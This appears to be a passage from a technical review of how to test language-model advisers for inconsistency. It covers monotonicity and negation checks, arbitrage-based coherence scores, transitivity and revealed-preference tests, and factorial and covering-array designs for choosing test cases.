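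The 5% is the share of suspects with at least one violation, and each suspect had five comparisons that could reveal one. These were the five worse records when the original answer was "no", since a milder record may properly lead to release, and the five milder records when it was "yes". If each of the 78 suspects had only one bad reversal, about 1% of these comparisons were violations.

Fluri and colleagues suggest that the failure rate was low because the description of each suspect had just a few features, which makes it easy to apply a simple rule. They found many more failures when they asked for forecasts.

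### Forecasts that can only rise or fall

Some quantities are hard to predict but can move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall, and the men's 100-metre world record cannot get slower. Fluri and colleagues wrote 50 questions about such quantities and asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 to forecast their values in five different years between 2025 and 2040. They asked each question three times at a temperature of zero, or six times at 0.5, and took the median forecast.

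The paper scores each set of five forecasts as (1 − ρ)/2, where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the forecasts with the order of the years (reversed for quantities that can only fall). The score is 0 when the orders match exactly and 1 when one is the reverse of the other. The paper counts a score above 0.2 as a strong violation. At a temperature of zero, 42% of GPT-3.5-turbo's sets and 16% of GPT-4's were strong violations. At a temperature of 0.5, the rates were 26% and 12%.

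The threshold is lenient. With five forecasts and no ties, the score equals the sum of the squared differences in rank divided by 40. Swapping two neighbouring forecasts gives 2/40 = 0.05. Reversing the first three gives 8/40 = 0.2, which still does not exceed the threshold.

Ranks also discard the size of an error. Suppose a model forecasts that the total number of people who have ever climbed the mountain will be 7,000, 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 in the first four years. This total can't fall, so a fifth forecast below 10,000 is an error. The score is 0.05 whether that forecast is 9,999 or 9,001, although the second is a drop of about a thousand people.

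Ties can also make consistent forecasts score badly. A forecaster might expect the 100-metre record to be 9.58 seconds in the first three years and 9.55 in the last two. These forecasts are consistent, but with the usual treatment of ties ρ is 0.87 and the score is 0.07, worse than for a set with one real reversal. If all five forecasts are equal, ρ is undefined. The share of pairs in the wrong order avoids both problems because a tie doesn't count as a failure.

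### What newer models do

Libert and colleagues tested nine recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as agents in three simulated jobs. In the first, a support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of her budget. The price rises over five levels, from a trivial fee to half her monthly pension. In the second, the agent responds to a chemical leak that threatens more and more harm, and in the third, to questions about increasingly sensitive personal data. The researchers worded each level five ways and collected 100 answers to each wording.

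If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of answers that take the action at each level, the measure is net movement divided by total movement:

M = |p₅ − p₁| / (|p₂ − p₁| + |p₃ − p₂| + |p₄ − p₃| + |p₅ − p₄|).

Suppose an agent recommends the upgrade 90%, 60%, 30%, 10% and 40% of the time as the price rises. The share moves by 110 percentage points in total but ends 50 points from where it began, so M is 50/110, or 0.45. Libert and colleagues also correct for sampling noise, and set M to 1 if a model's reversals are within that noise.

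In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, M was at least 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved as one would hope with the elderly customer, recommending the upgrade 96% of the time at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less often as the price rose to the fourth price level, but then more often when it cost half her pension.

These scores slightly overstate how well the models do. M does not measure the direction of movement, so an agent that recommended the upgrade more often at every price increase would also score 1. Libert and colleagues allow this deliberately, because they regard both choices in each job as defensible. M also averages over the five wordings, and at one level the wording alone moved one model's rate by 99 percentage points. A smooth average can therefore hide reversals that a user would see when two cases differ in both severity and wording.

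Results are less favourable for advice on loans. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) described cases such as loan applications as lists of factors, each favourable or unfavourable. Qwen 3 models rated the chance of an outcome on a seven-step scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". Across 7,680 pairs of cases, the ratings were in the expected order 87.6% of the time.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, report still more reversals. They asked models for probabilities from 0 to 100 on sequences of four items in which the evidence grew steadily stronger. In English, the estimates of five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, moved the wrong way on 28% to 33% of the steps between items. The same models rarely made the simpler error of rating two events together as more probable than one of them alone. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that training corrects one-step errors more readily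 than errors across a sequence. But the rates were so similar across models that the test items may be partly responsible. Two models failed on exactly a third of the steps, an average of one per sequence, and one misplaced item in each sequence could produce that. Ruling this out would require checking the sequences by hand.

The answer scale probably explains some of the differences between these results. A drop from 62% to 60% counts as a reversal on a scale of 0 to 100, but it disappears on a seven-step scale or in a yes-or-no decision. Since the models and tasks also differ, the rates do not show that models have become less consistent since the bail experiment. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models uniformly respect dominance in choices between lotteries, where "better" has an exact numerical meaning.

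### Holding an adviser to its earlier decisions

A court that has granted a claim on weak facts should also grant it on stronger ones. Lawyers call this a fortiori reasoning, and the philosopher John Horty formalised it as the result model of precedent. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains the model with disputes in which each fact favours one side. For example, the fact that a product can be reverse-engineered favours the defendant.

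Take an earlier case s with some outcome. Let F(s) be the facts in s that favour that outcome and A(s) the facts that count against it. A new case s′ must get the same outcome if

F(s) ⊆ F(s′) and A(s′) ⊆ A(s),

as *When Precedents Clash* (2024) sets out the condition. The new case has all the old reasons for the outcome, perhaps with others, and no new reasons against it. This is dominance again, with the decider's own past decision as the standard.

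Suppose the triage adviser sent a caller to emergency who was short of breath at rest and feverish, but whose symptoms were improving. A second caller has the same two symptoms, has recently had surgery, and is not improving. If the adviser doesn't send the second caller to emergency, it contradicts its first decision. Testers can spot this without a rule for who belongs in emergency, but they do need to know whether each fact makes a case more or less urgent.

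Such a contradiction affects later cases too. A third caller is short of breath at rest and feverish, has not had surgery and is not improving. This caller has a stronger case for emergency care than the first caller, for whom the adviser recommended it, but a weaker case than the second, for whom it did not. Any recommendation will therefore contradict one of the earlier decisions.

A tester could run this check on a log of real conversations instead of writing vignettes. The log would have to be long, because most pairs of real callers differ in ways that make them incomparable.

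Horty's second account, the reason model, also uses the judge's stated reasons. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) describes a precedent in this model as the facts, the outcome, and the facts favouring that outcome that the judge considered sufficient to outweigh those against it. If the adviser had said that breathlessness at rest was reason enough to send the first caller to emergency, it would also have to send a caller who had that symptom but no fever, provided that nothing new counted against it. The reason model makes more cases comparable, but a violation might show only that the adviser had explained its first decision wrongly. The result model uses only the decisions, so it is the safer test for a language model.

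### Ceilings and thresholds

Once a model has told a caller to go to emergency, its advice can't become more urgent, so adding symptoms can only show whether it becomes less urgent. In the chemical leak, all nine models had a perfect M, but some already intervened at the lowest level of harm, so they could not respond more strongly as the harm increased.

A limited range can also distort a comparison between two rules. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to predict how real loans would have turned out at other interest rates. The first rule is that a loan the borrower repaid should still be repaid at a lower rate, and 99.6% of the predictions followed it. Only 85.3% followed the second rule, that a loan the lender wrote off should still fail at a higher rate. The model predicted failure for fewer than one loan in ten, which makes the first rule easy to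 satisfy. A model that always predicted repayment would pass every test of the first rule and fail every test of the second.

Between the extremes, advice often depends on thresholds. If the adviser recommends a clinic for any temperature from 38 to 39.5 °C, raising it from 38.2 to 38.6 °C should not change the advice, so testers learn little when the pair passes. Monotonicity checks also cannot show whether a threshold is in the right place, because an adviser that recommends no care below 41 °C would pass all of them. Testers can report how many of the passed pairs were ties, meaning the advice stayed the same, and choose levels far enough apart that a doctor would expect the advice to change.

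### Factors without an agreed direction

Some factors are harmful when too low or too high. A body temperature of 35 °C is more worrying than one of 37 °C, so a test that treats every extra degree as worse would report a fault where none exists. The tester can split the scale at its safest point and check each side separately. Similarly, the credit scorecards in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) treat risk as rising with the number of open loans but exempt the value zero, which the paper describes as common practice. A likely reason is that someone who has never borrowed has no record of repaying.

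The right direction can also depend on the question. Fluri and colleagues asked about bail because they were less sure how a longer criminal record should change a prediction of reoffending. They note that beyond some number of past crimes, one more might conceivably make a further offence less likely. Even then, it would be unfair to release someone because of a worse record. They also tried the reoffending question and found similar inconsistencies, assuming that risk does rise with the record.

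*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) proposes letting people use monotonicity to contest automated decisions, for instance when their score was lowered by a feature that should have raised it. The paper also says that some non-monotonic decisions are justified, because the relationship between a feature and what it stands for can change direction. Monotonicity in such a feature is therefore a soft relation.

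## When do separate recommendations contradict one another?

An adviser can respond correctly to every change in a case and still contradict itself when the client changes the question. Suppose a client who owns shares in one company asks, "Should I sell my shares?" and then, in a new conversation, "Should I keep my shares?" If the adviser says yes both times, the client can't follow both answers.

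Testers have to word such pairs carefully. If the client had asked whether it would be reasonable to sell the shares and whether it would be reasonable to keep them, the adviser could properly say yes to both. Answering no to both would not be a contradiction either, because she could sell half of them.

An adviser can answer yes to both "Should I sell?" and "Should I keep it?" by chance. If it favours selling in 60% of conversations and keeping in the other 40%, it will answer yes to both questions in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of pairs, but the two rates of yes will still add up to 100%. If the rates were 80% and 70%, random variation between runs could not explain the excess over 100%, and the adviser would probably be agreeing with whatever the client suggested.

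Recent models still make this kind of error. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports that open and commercial models often repeated their original answer after testers negated the question. A medical adviser with this fault might recommend a painkiller to a patient, then name the same one when asked which she should not take. When the models did change their answers, 87% to 98% of the new answers were of the right kind, as another painkiller would be in this example.

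Negative wording can encourage a yes answer. "Is it not correct that the shares will fall?" sounds like a request for agreement, so *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also uses the more neutral pair "Is it true that …?" and "Is it false that …?". *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) uses matched wording for patients' questions. Its 11,776 questions, based on 368 medical reviews, present a treatment either positively or negatively. The model gets the same evidence with both versions, so it should not endorse the treatment in one and reject it in the other.

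### Probabilities that do not fit together

Advice to sell often depends on a forecast, such as a 70% chance that the company will lose its main customer. If the adviser separately gives a 50% chance that the company will keep that customer, the forecasts add up to 120% instead of 100%. Testers can use numbers like these to measure how large a contradiction is.

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran three checks of this kind on GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, using the same 0-to-1 scale and 0.2 threshold for a strong violation as in their monotonicity check.

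The negation check used 175 pairs of questions about an event A and its opposite, with the score

|Pr(A) − (1 − Pr(not A))|.

For the company's customer, this is |0.7 − 0.5| = 0.2. The paraphrase check used three rewordings of each of 104 questions, and its score is the largest difference between the forecasts for any two wordings:

max |Pr(Aᵢ) − Pr(Aⱼ)|.

The third check used 51 sets of four questions, which asked for the probabilities of A, of B, of A if B happens, and of B if A happens. These give two ways to calculate the chance that both events happen, and Bayes' rule requires the results to be equal. The score is

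√|Pr(A | B) Pr(B) − Pr(B | A) Pr(A)|.

The table gives the share of strong violations with the ordinary prompt and with a prompt that told the model to write down the opposite question first and then answer both together.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, ordinary | GPT-3.5-turbo, with opposite | GPT-4, ordinary | GPT-4, with opposite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | 52.6% | 37.1% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
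| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 41.3% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 51.0% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

Randomness explains only a small part of these failures. Fluri and colleagues tested this by asking exactly the same question four times and scoring the answers as if the questions had been paraphrases. Randomness accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5-turbo on negation but only a little better on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex checks may keep exposing failures as models improve. However, the Bayes check is stricter than the others because its score uses a square root. Suppose a model gives A and B a 50% chance each, puts B at 50% if A happens, and puts A at 60% if B happens. The two products are 0.25 and 0.30, and the square root of their difference gives a score of about 0.22. An error of ten points in one forecast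 can therefore count as a strong violation, whereas a strong violation of the negation check requires a gap of more than 20 points.

Fluri and colleagues used the special prompt to test whether an improvement on one check carries over to others. It helped with negation, but both models became less consistent across paraphrases. On Bayes' rule, GPT-4's failures rose from 30 sets to 35 and GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 35 to 26, changes they do not consider significant. They also told the models to rewrite each question in a standard form before answering it. This did not help even with paraphrases, where GPT-4's failure rate rose from 12.5% to 14.4%. They suspect that a better prompt exists, but a developer who removes one kind of contradiction can't assume that the others are gone.

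### What a trader could earn

Scores from different formulas are hard to compare. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common unit, the guaranteed profit a trader could earn by betting against the forecasts.

Each forecast can be treated as a price in a betting market. A trader who moves the price of an event from p to q receives ln q − ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Either amount can be negative. The price has to move as people trade. If it stayed fixed, a trader could make unlimited profit from even a tiny inconsistency by repeating a bet that is guaranteed to win.

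Suppose the adviser gives a 0.6 chance that the company loses its main customer and a 0.6 chance that it doesn't. The trader moves both prices to 0.5. If the company loses the customer, the trader earns

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041.

If the company keeps the customer, the two terms swap places and the total is the same. Any other pair of prices that adds up to 1 would earn more in one outcome and less in the other, so 0.041 is the most the trader can guarantee. The trader's prices, 0.5 for each event, also serve as a repaired forecast.

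For any forecasts a for an event and b for its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

and the repaired probability of the event is

√(a(1 − b)) / (√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

This measure scores the same gap higher when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are 0.1 away from 1. The first pair gives a profit of 0.010 and the second gives 0.057, because moving from a 1% to an 11% chance greatly changes the odds.

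Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure and apply the measure to ten checks. One check requires that the chance of two events both happening be no greater than the chance of either one. On questions taken from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed 58% of negation checks and 56% of paraphrase checks. It failed 27% of the checks in which one event implies another, as in the World Cup example. The negation rate is not comparable with GPT-4's much lower rate in the 2023 tests, because here a gap of ten percentage points near 50% is enough to fail.

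The team also built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o-mini related questions and returns a probability adjusted to be consistent with the answers. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others. Greater consistency does not by itself show that a forecaster is more accurate.

A theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti covers all such checks. Bettors can guarantee themselves a profit against a set of probabilities exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using this theorem to evaluate language models without labelled answers. A tester invents events whose logical relations are known, asks the model for the probability of each, and calculates the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. Against the two forecasts of 0.6, a trader could stake 50 cents on each event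 not happening. The trader would lose 20 cents on the event that happened and gain 30 cents on the other, a sure profit of 10 cents.

### Rankings that go in circles

Advisers often recommend one option over another without giving a probability. Such recommendations are transitive if an adviser that recommends A over B and B over C also recommends A over C. An adviser's recommendations are not transitive if it recommends bonds over gold, shares over bonds, and gold over shares. A client who holds gold and follows each recommendation will switch to bonds, then to shares, then back to gold, paying a fee each time. Economists call this a money pump.

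Testing with only three options is weak, because an adviser choosing at random would produce a loop only a quarter of the time. With seven options there are 21 pairs, and a random adviser would avoid loops only about 0.24% of the time.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster tested twelve models on six requirements, including transitivity. Each menu gave the expected return and the standard deviation (a measure of risk) of two or three investments, and the model replied with a single letter. For most of the tests, they also reordered the options and averaged the results to remove any preference for a position. The scores run from 0 to 1.

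| Requirement | What the model has to do | Range across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Choose one of the listed options | 0.758–1.000 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical options equal probability | 0.000–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer an option with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 |
| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a worse option gradually becomes the better one | 1.000 |
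| Transitivity | Rank three options without a loop | 0.857–1.000 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two options when a worse third is added | 0.122–0.920 |

The transitivity scores are well above chance. A random adviser would score 50%, because Buchanan and Foster scored only the sets in which the first two choices implied an answer to the third. The perfect monotonicity scores mean that the better investment always had the higher probability, not that the models always chose it.

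Most models did worst on reflexivity. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1, meaning they almost always chose the same letter when the two investments were identical. This position bias does not harm the client when the options are the same, but it can decide the recommendation when they are nearly equal.

### Options that should not matter

Suppose a caller can see a pharmacist or go to a nearby clinic, and the adviser recommends the pharmacist. The caller then mentions a second clinic that is farther away but otherwise identical, and the adviser now recommends the nearby clinic. The second clinic gives no reason to prefer the first one to the pharmacist, so the advice violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option should not change the preference between existing ones.

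Psychologists have found this pattern in people. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) calls it the attraction effect and traces it to work by Huber and colleagues in 1982. Adding an option that is clearly worse than one of the original two, but not clearly worse than the other, reverses the choice between them.

Buchanan and Foster used a stricter version of the rule, which requires the odds between the original options to stay the same. If the odds change by a factor r, where r is at least 1, their score is 2/(1 + r), so a score of 0.5 means that the odds tripled or fell to a third. A change of that size may or may not alter the recommendation. If the odds in favour of an investment fall from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, it remains the most likely choice. If they fall from 2 to 1 to 2 to 3, the recommendation flips.

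They argue that position bias makes the odds unreliable, because models with severe position bias, such as Gemma 4, also had some of the worst independence scores. The results across all twelve models support this only weakly, since the correlation between the reflexivity score, which measures position bias, and the independence score is about 0.24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.000 on reflexivity but 0.802 on independence, while Gemma 2 scored 0.797 on reflexivity and 0.327 on independence.

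The stricter rule has exceptions, such as when one option is an exact copy of another. Suppose an adviser chooses A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. If the tester adds a copy of A, the adviser may reasonably split the 40% evenly between A and its copy. B then becomes the most frequent answer, although the adviser's preferences haven't changed.

*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tests how a commercial decision model responds when one topic is added to the list it uses to sort bank customers' messages. Adding an ordinary topic changed the model's top choice for 5–6% of messages, and adding a copy of an existing topic changed it for 15%. When the original choice was close, the rates were 14–16% and 31%. Accuracy stayed at about 85–86% throughout.

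### Advice on spending a budget

An adviser sometimes has to divide a budget rather than choose one option. Suppose a household has $10 a week for bread and fruit. In the first week a loaf costs $2 and a bag of fruit $1, and the adviser recommends four loaves and two bags. In the second week the prices are reversed, and it recommends two loaves and four bags. Each basket costs $10 at the prices in the week it was recommended.

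In the first week, the second basket would have cost $8, leaving $2 unspent, but the adviser recommended the first. This reveals a preference for the first basket. In the second week, the first basket would also have cost $8, but the adviser recommended the second, which reveals the opposite preference. No stable taste for bread and fruit can explain both recommendations.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such loops of any length. One basket is directly revealed preferred to another if the adviser chose it when the other cost no more. A chain of these comparisons violates the axiom if it returns to the basket it started from and at least one rejected basket cost strictly less than the one chosen over it. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) contrasts this with the weak axiom of revealed preference, which forbids only loops between two baskets. Paul Samuelson introduced the weak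 axiom in 1938, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

In 1967, Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies the generalised axiom if and only if some utility function explains all of them. A utility function assigns a value to every basket, and here each chosen basket must have the highest value that the budget allows. To find out whether one exists, the tester looks for a value u for each basket and a positive number λ for each week, which represents the value of an extra dollar. For every pair of weeks s and t, these must satisfy

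uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ × (cost of basket s in week t − cost of basket t in week t).

In the bread example, one inequality requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁, so the second basket must be worth less than the first. The other requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂, so the second basket must also be worth more than the first, and no numbers can satisfy both inequalities.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how far a set of choices departs from the axiom. The tester multiplies the money spent by a number e between 0 and 1, and counts a comparison only if the passed-over basket cost no more than the reduced amount. The index is the upper limit of the values of e for which no loops remain. In the example, both comparisons vanish once e falls below 0.8, because $8 is then more than e × $10, so the index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means the choices are fully consistent. The index depends on the worst loop, so it does not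 show how many loops there are.

Andrews reports a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in each area, higher than that of human subjects in comparable experiments. But the experiment used relatively few budgets, each covering only two goods, which leaves less room for loops. *GARP-EFM* (2026) reports a more demanding test of people, in which only 20 of 154 consumers satisfied the axiom across 50 budgets. The mean index for all 154 was 0.870.

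An adviser that recommends different baskets to two households with different tastes has not contradicted itself, so applying the axiom to advice requires some care. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions. He also cites research in which specialist roles such as "biotechnology expert" made choices considerably less consistent. According to the survey, results also vary with the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

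Andrews argues for tests based on theorems like Afriat's because, if a model's choices satisfy the axiom, no further test of the same choices can rule out that they maximise some utility function, though that function may be a terrible one. Andrews also describes a theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that testers could use to check whether one set of beliefs and one utility function together explain a model's investment choices. As of August 2026, he had found no such test of a language model.

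### Random answers and mixtures of rankings

A language model may give different answers to the same question, which makes loops harder to interpret. Suppose an adviser answers each question by drawing one of three rankings at random: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It then recommends A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Its majority answers form a loop, although every answer follows a consistent ranking.

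To test for such a mixture, let P(A,B) be the probability that the adviser prefers A to B. Any ranking that places A above B and B above C must also place A above C. For every mixture of rankings, therefore,

P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1.

The three-ranking adviser passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. An adviser that always prefers A to B and B to C, but prefers A to C only half the time, fails because 1 + 1 − 1/2 = 1.5, which is more than 1. With up to five options, testers need only apply this inequality to every set of three options, along with the basic rules of probability. With six or more, they have to check whether the probabilities are a weighted average of complete rankings.

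Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, used this test on five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The models read pairs of one-sentence vignettes, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety, and chose the morally worse one. The vignettes had six levels of severity, and each pair appeared in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 comparisons per model and 60 sets in all. Wasson and colleagues read the probability of each answer from the model's output.

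In 36 of the 60 sets (60%), a single ranking agreed with the model's choices at least half the time in every pair, compared with the 0.24% of sets expected from random preferences. Agreement reached 90% in every pair in only eight sets, six of which came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of rankings could explain the choices in 13 sets.

The last figure may make the models look less orderly than they are. If a model prefers A to B and B to C every time, and A to C 90% of the time, the sum is 1.1 and no mixture of rankings fits. Yet the ranking A, B, C matches at least 90% of the model's choices in every pair.

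Sensitivity to presentation order is more clearly a fault. Swapping the two vignettes changed the ranking or the loops in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. At one severity level, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and as the second least bad in the other.

Averaging over the order in which options are presented can hide a contradiction. Suppose a model prefers A to B and B to C 70% of the time in either order, but prefers A to C 20% of the time in one order and 90% in the other. In the first order, the model's majority preferences form a loop, and it fails the mixture test because 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 1. Averaged over both orders, the model prefers A to C 55% of the time, so it has no loop and passes the mixture test.

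The same thing happened when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now had a consistent ranking and passed the mixture test. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking did not match any of the individual sets. Buchanan and Foster also averaged over positions, which may partly explain the high transitivity scores they reported. Investments described by two numbers are also easier to rank than moral violations.

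Both studies made the models answer without reasoning first. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests models on the axioms behind expected utility, including transitivity. According to Andrews's summary, violations were widespread, but there were substantially fewer when models generated more reasoning before answering. The two studies' rates may therefore overstate how often a model that reasons first contradicts itself.

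## Which combinations of inputs reveal an inconsistency?

Testers can find a fault only if they test the cells that expose it. Suppose the triage service's testers now vary four yes/no factors: whether the caller has a head injury, takes a blood thinner, has a fever, and is over 75. This gives 2⁴ = 16 cells. Four digits label each cell, in the same order as the factors, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For example, cell 1100 is a caller aged 75 or under who has a head injury, takes a blood thinner and has no fever.

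The adviser recommends a clinic visit for callers with a head injury, but recommends staying home if they also take a blood thinner. It recommends staying home for everyone without a head injury. Blood thinners make bleeding inside the skull more dangerous, so taking one should never make the advice less urgent. The fault is an interaction, meaning the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here, the blood thinner changes the advice only for callers with a head injury.

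Testers can choose cells in five main ways.

| Design | Cells tested | Four yes/no factors | Ten yes/no factors | What testers can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One factor at a time | A baseline, then each factor changed alone | 5 | 11 | Faults that need two changes from the baseline |
| Full factorial | Every cell | 16 | 1,024 | Faults that depend on facts outside the design |
| Fractional factorial | A balanced part of the cells, such as half | 8 | 512 | Which of several effects caused a difference |
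| Covering array for pairs | A few cells that contain every pair of levels | 5 | 6 | Faults that need three or more particular levels |
| Guided search | Variations on the cells with the worst results so far | Depends on budget | Depends on budget | Faults unlike those the search has found |

### One factor at a time

The simplest plan is to start with a healthy caller and change one fact at a time, which gives cells 0000, 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. The adviser recommends the clinic for the head injury and staying home in the other four cells. None of these answers breaks monotonicity, but the plan never tests a caller with both a head injury and a blood thinner.

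This plan leaves out a quarter of the possible pairs of levels. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the number of possible combinations of levels for t factors as vᵗ × C(n, t), where n is the number of factors, v is the number of levels of each, and C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t factors from n. With four yes/no factors, there are 2² × 6 = 24 pairs, and the five cells cover 18 of them. For every two factors, the testers see cases with neither, only the first and only the second, but never both.

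The result also depends on the baseline. If the testers start with a caller who has a head injury, their five cells include both 1000 and 1100, and the fault is obvious. Testers who can run only this design should therefore repeat it from several baselines.

Tests for social bias can also miss problems if they change only one attribute at a time. *HInter* (2025) presents a tool that replaces words for two attributes, such as race and gender, first separately and then together. Some biases appear only when both attributes change, and the paper calls these "hidden intersectional biases."

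### Testing every cell

A full factorial design includes all 16 cells. Testers can switch each of the four factors under eight settings of the other three, so the design contains 4 × 8 = 32 matched comparisons. The only failures are the four comparisons that add a blood thinner to a head injury, with or without fever and in either age group. Testers therefore learn both that the fault exists and when it occurs.

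Each added yes/no factor doubles the number of input combinations. Researchers have tested medical triage advice under all 16 combinations in an experiment, but a hiring experiment had 172,800. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs that each have ten possible values, which makes 10²⁰ combinations.

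Even a full factorial covers only the factors and levels that the testers thought of. If the adviser mishandles one brand of blood thinner and every vignette names another, all 32 comparisons may pass.

### Half the cells, and aliasing

A fractional factorial design uses a balanced part of the full set. For example, the testers might keep only the eight cells with an even number of yeses. Half of these callers take a blood thinner, and the other factors are split evenly too. Any two of the eight cells differ in at least two factors, so the testers have no matched pairs and must compare averages.

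Averages like these can mislead. The table adds a second adviser, which ignores blood thinners and sends callers to the clinic if they have at least two of the other three factors.

| Cell | Faulty adviser | Second adviser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0000 | home | home |
| 0011 | home | clinic |
| 1001 | clinic | clinic |
| 1010 | clinic | clinic |
| 0101 | home | home |
| 0110 | home | home |
| 1100 | home | home |
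| 1111 | home | clinic |

The first four callers do not take a blood thinner, and the last four do. The faulty adviser recommends the clinic to two of the first four and none of the last four. The second adviser recommends it to three of the first four and one of the last four. For both advisers, taking a blood thinner seems to lower the rate of clinic recommendations by 50 percentage points, although it has no effect on the second adviser's recommendations.

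This confusion is called aliasing. In these eight cells, a caller takes a blood thinner exactly when an odd number of the other factors are present. Comparing callers with and without a blood thinner therefore also compares callers who have one or three of the other factors with callers who have none or two. The second adviser responds to the number of other factors, and in the half fraction this response looks like an effect of the blood thinner.

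Pairs of factors have the same problem. In these cells, head injury and blood thinner are both present or both absent exactly when the same is true of fever and age over 75. The estimated interaction is therefore the same for both pairs, and only cells from the other half can separate the two interactions.

Testers usually accept this because they expect interactions among three or more factors to be small. *When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a fractional factorial design to generate 5,000 vignettes about ethical decisions in organisations. Across three older models, including GPT-4o, describing resources as scarce raised the endorsement rate by 12.0 percentage points, while describing the outcome as severe lowered it by 11.3. The preprint estimates the combined effect of several unfavourable descriptions at 25 to 28 points, depending on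 the assumptions made about interactions. Testers could measure that effect directly by running the relevant combinations enough times.

### Covering arrays

For any t factors, a covering array of strength t contains every combination of their levels at least once. For the triage example, five cells are enough to cover all pairs of levels.

| Factors | 0000 | 0111 | 1011 | 1101 | 1110 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
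| Head injury, blood thinner | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Head injury, fever | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| Head injury, over 75 | 00 | 01 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Blood thinner, fever | 00 | 11 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| Blood thinner, over 75 | 00 | 11 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
| Fever, over 75 | 00 | 11 | 11 | 01 | 10 |

Every row of the table contains 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the array covers all 24 pairs. It uses no more cells than changing one factor at a time, which covers only 18.

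*Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2018) gives a formula for the size of the smallest such array. With k yes/no factors, it is the smallest number of cells N for which k ≤ C(N − 1, ⌈N/2⌉), where ⌈N/2⌉ is N/2 rounded up. Four cells can cover only three factors, because C(3, 2) = 3, five can cover four, and six can cover ten. Factors with more levels need more cells. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) gives an example in which ten tests cover all pairs for a system with four components and three options for each. Testing every combination would take 81.

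Covering arrays suit ordinary software because a single bad combination often makes a program crash, but an adviser that wrongly tells someone to stay home shows no visible failure. The array contains two callers with a head injury and a blood thinner, 1101 and 1110, and the faulty adviser sends both home. No two cells in the array differ in just one factor, so the testers have no matched case to compare with either caller. Dominance doesn't reveal the fault either. Cell 0000 is milder than the other four and also gets "home", which is consistent. Among those four, each cell is worse than any other in one respect and better in another.

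The testers therefore have to add a follow-up case for each cell. If they switch the blood thinner in all five, they get ten cells and five direct tests of that factor. Three of these tests fail: 1001 against 1101, 1010 against 1110, and 1011 against 1111.

Testers who don't know which factor to suspect can switch each of the four factors in turn. In this small example, that covers all 16 cells, so the array doesn't reduce the number of cells to test. With ten factors, six cells and their ten follow-ups each come to at most 66 cells, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

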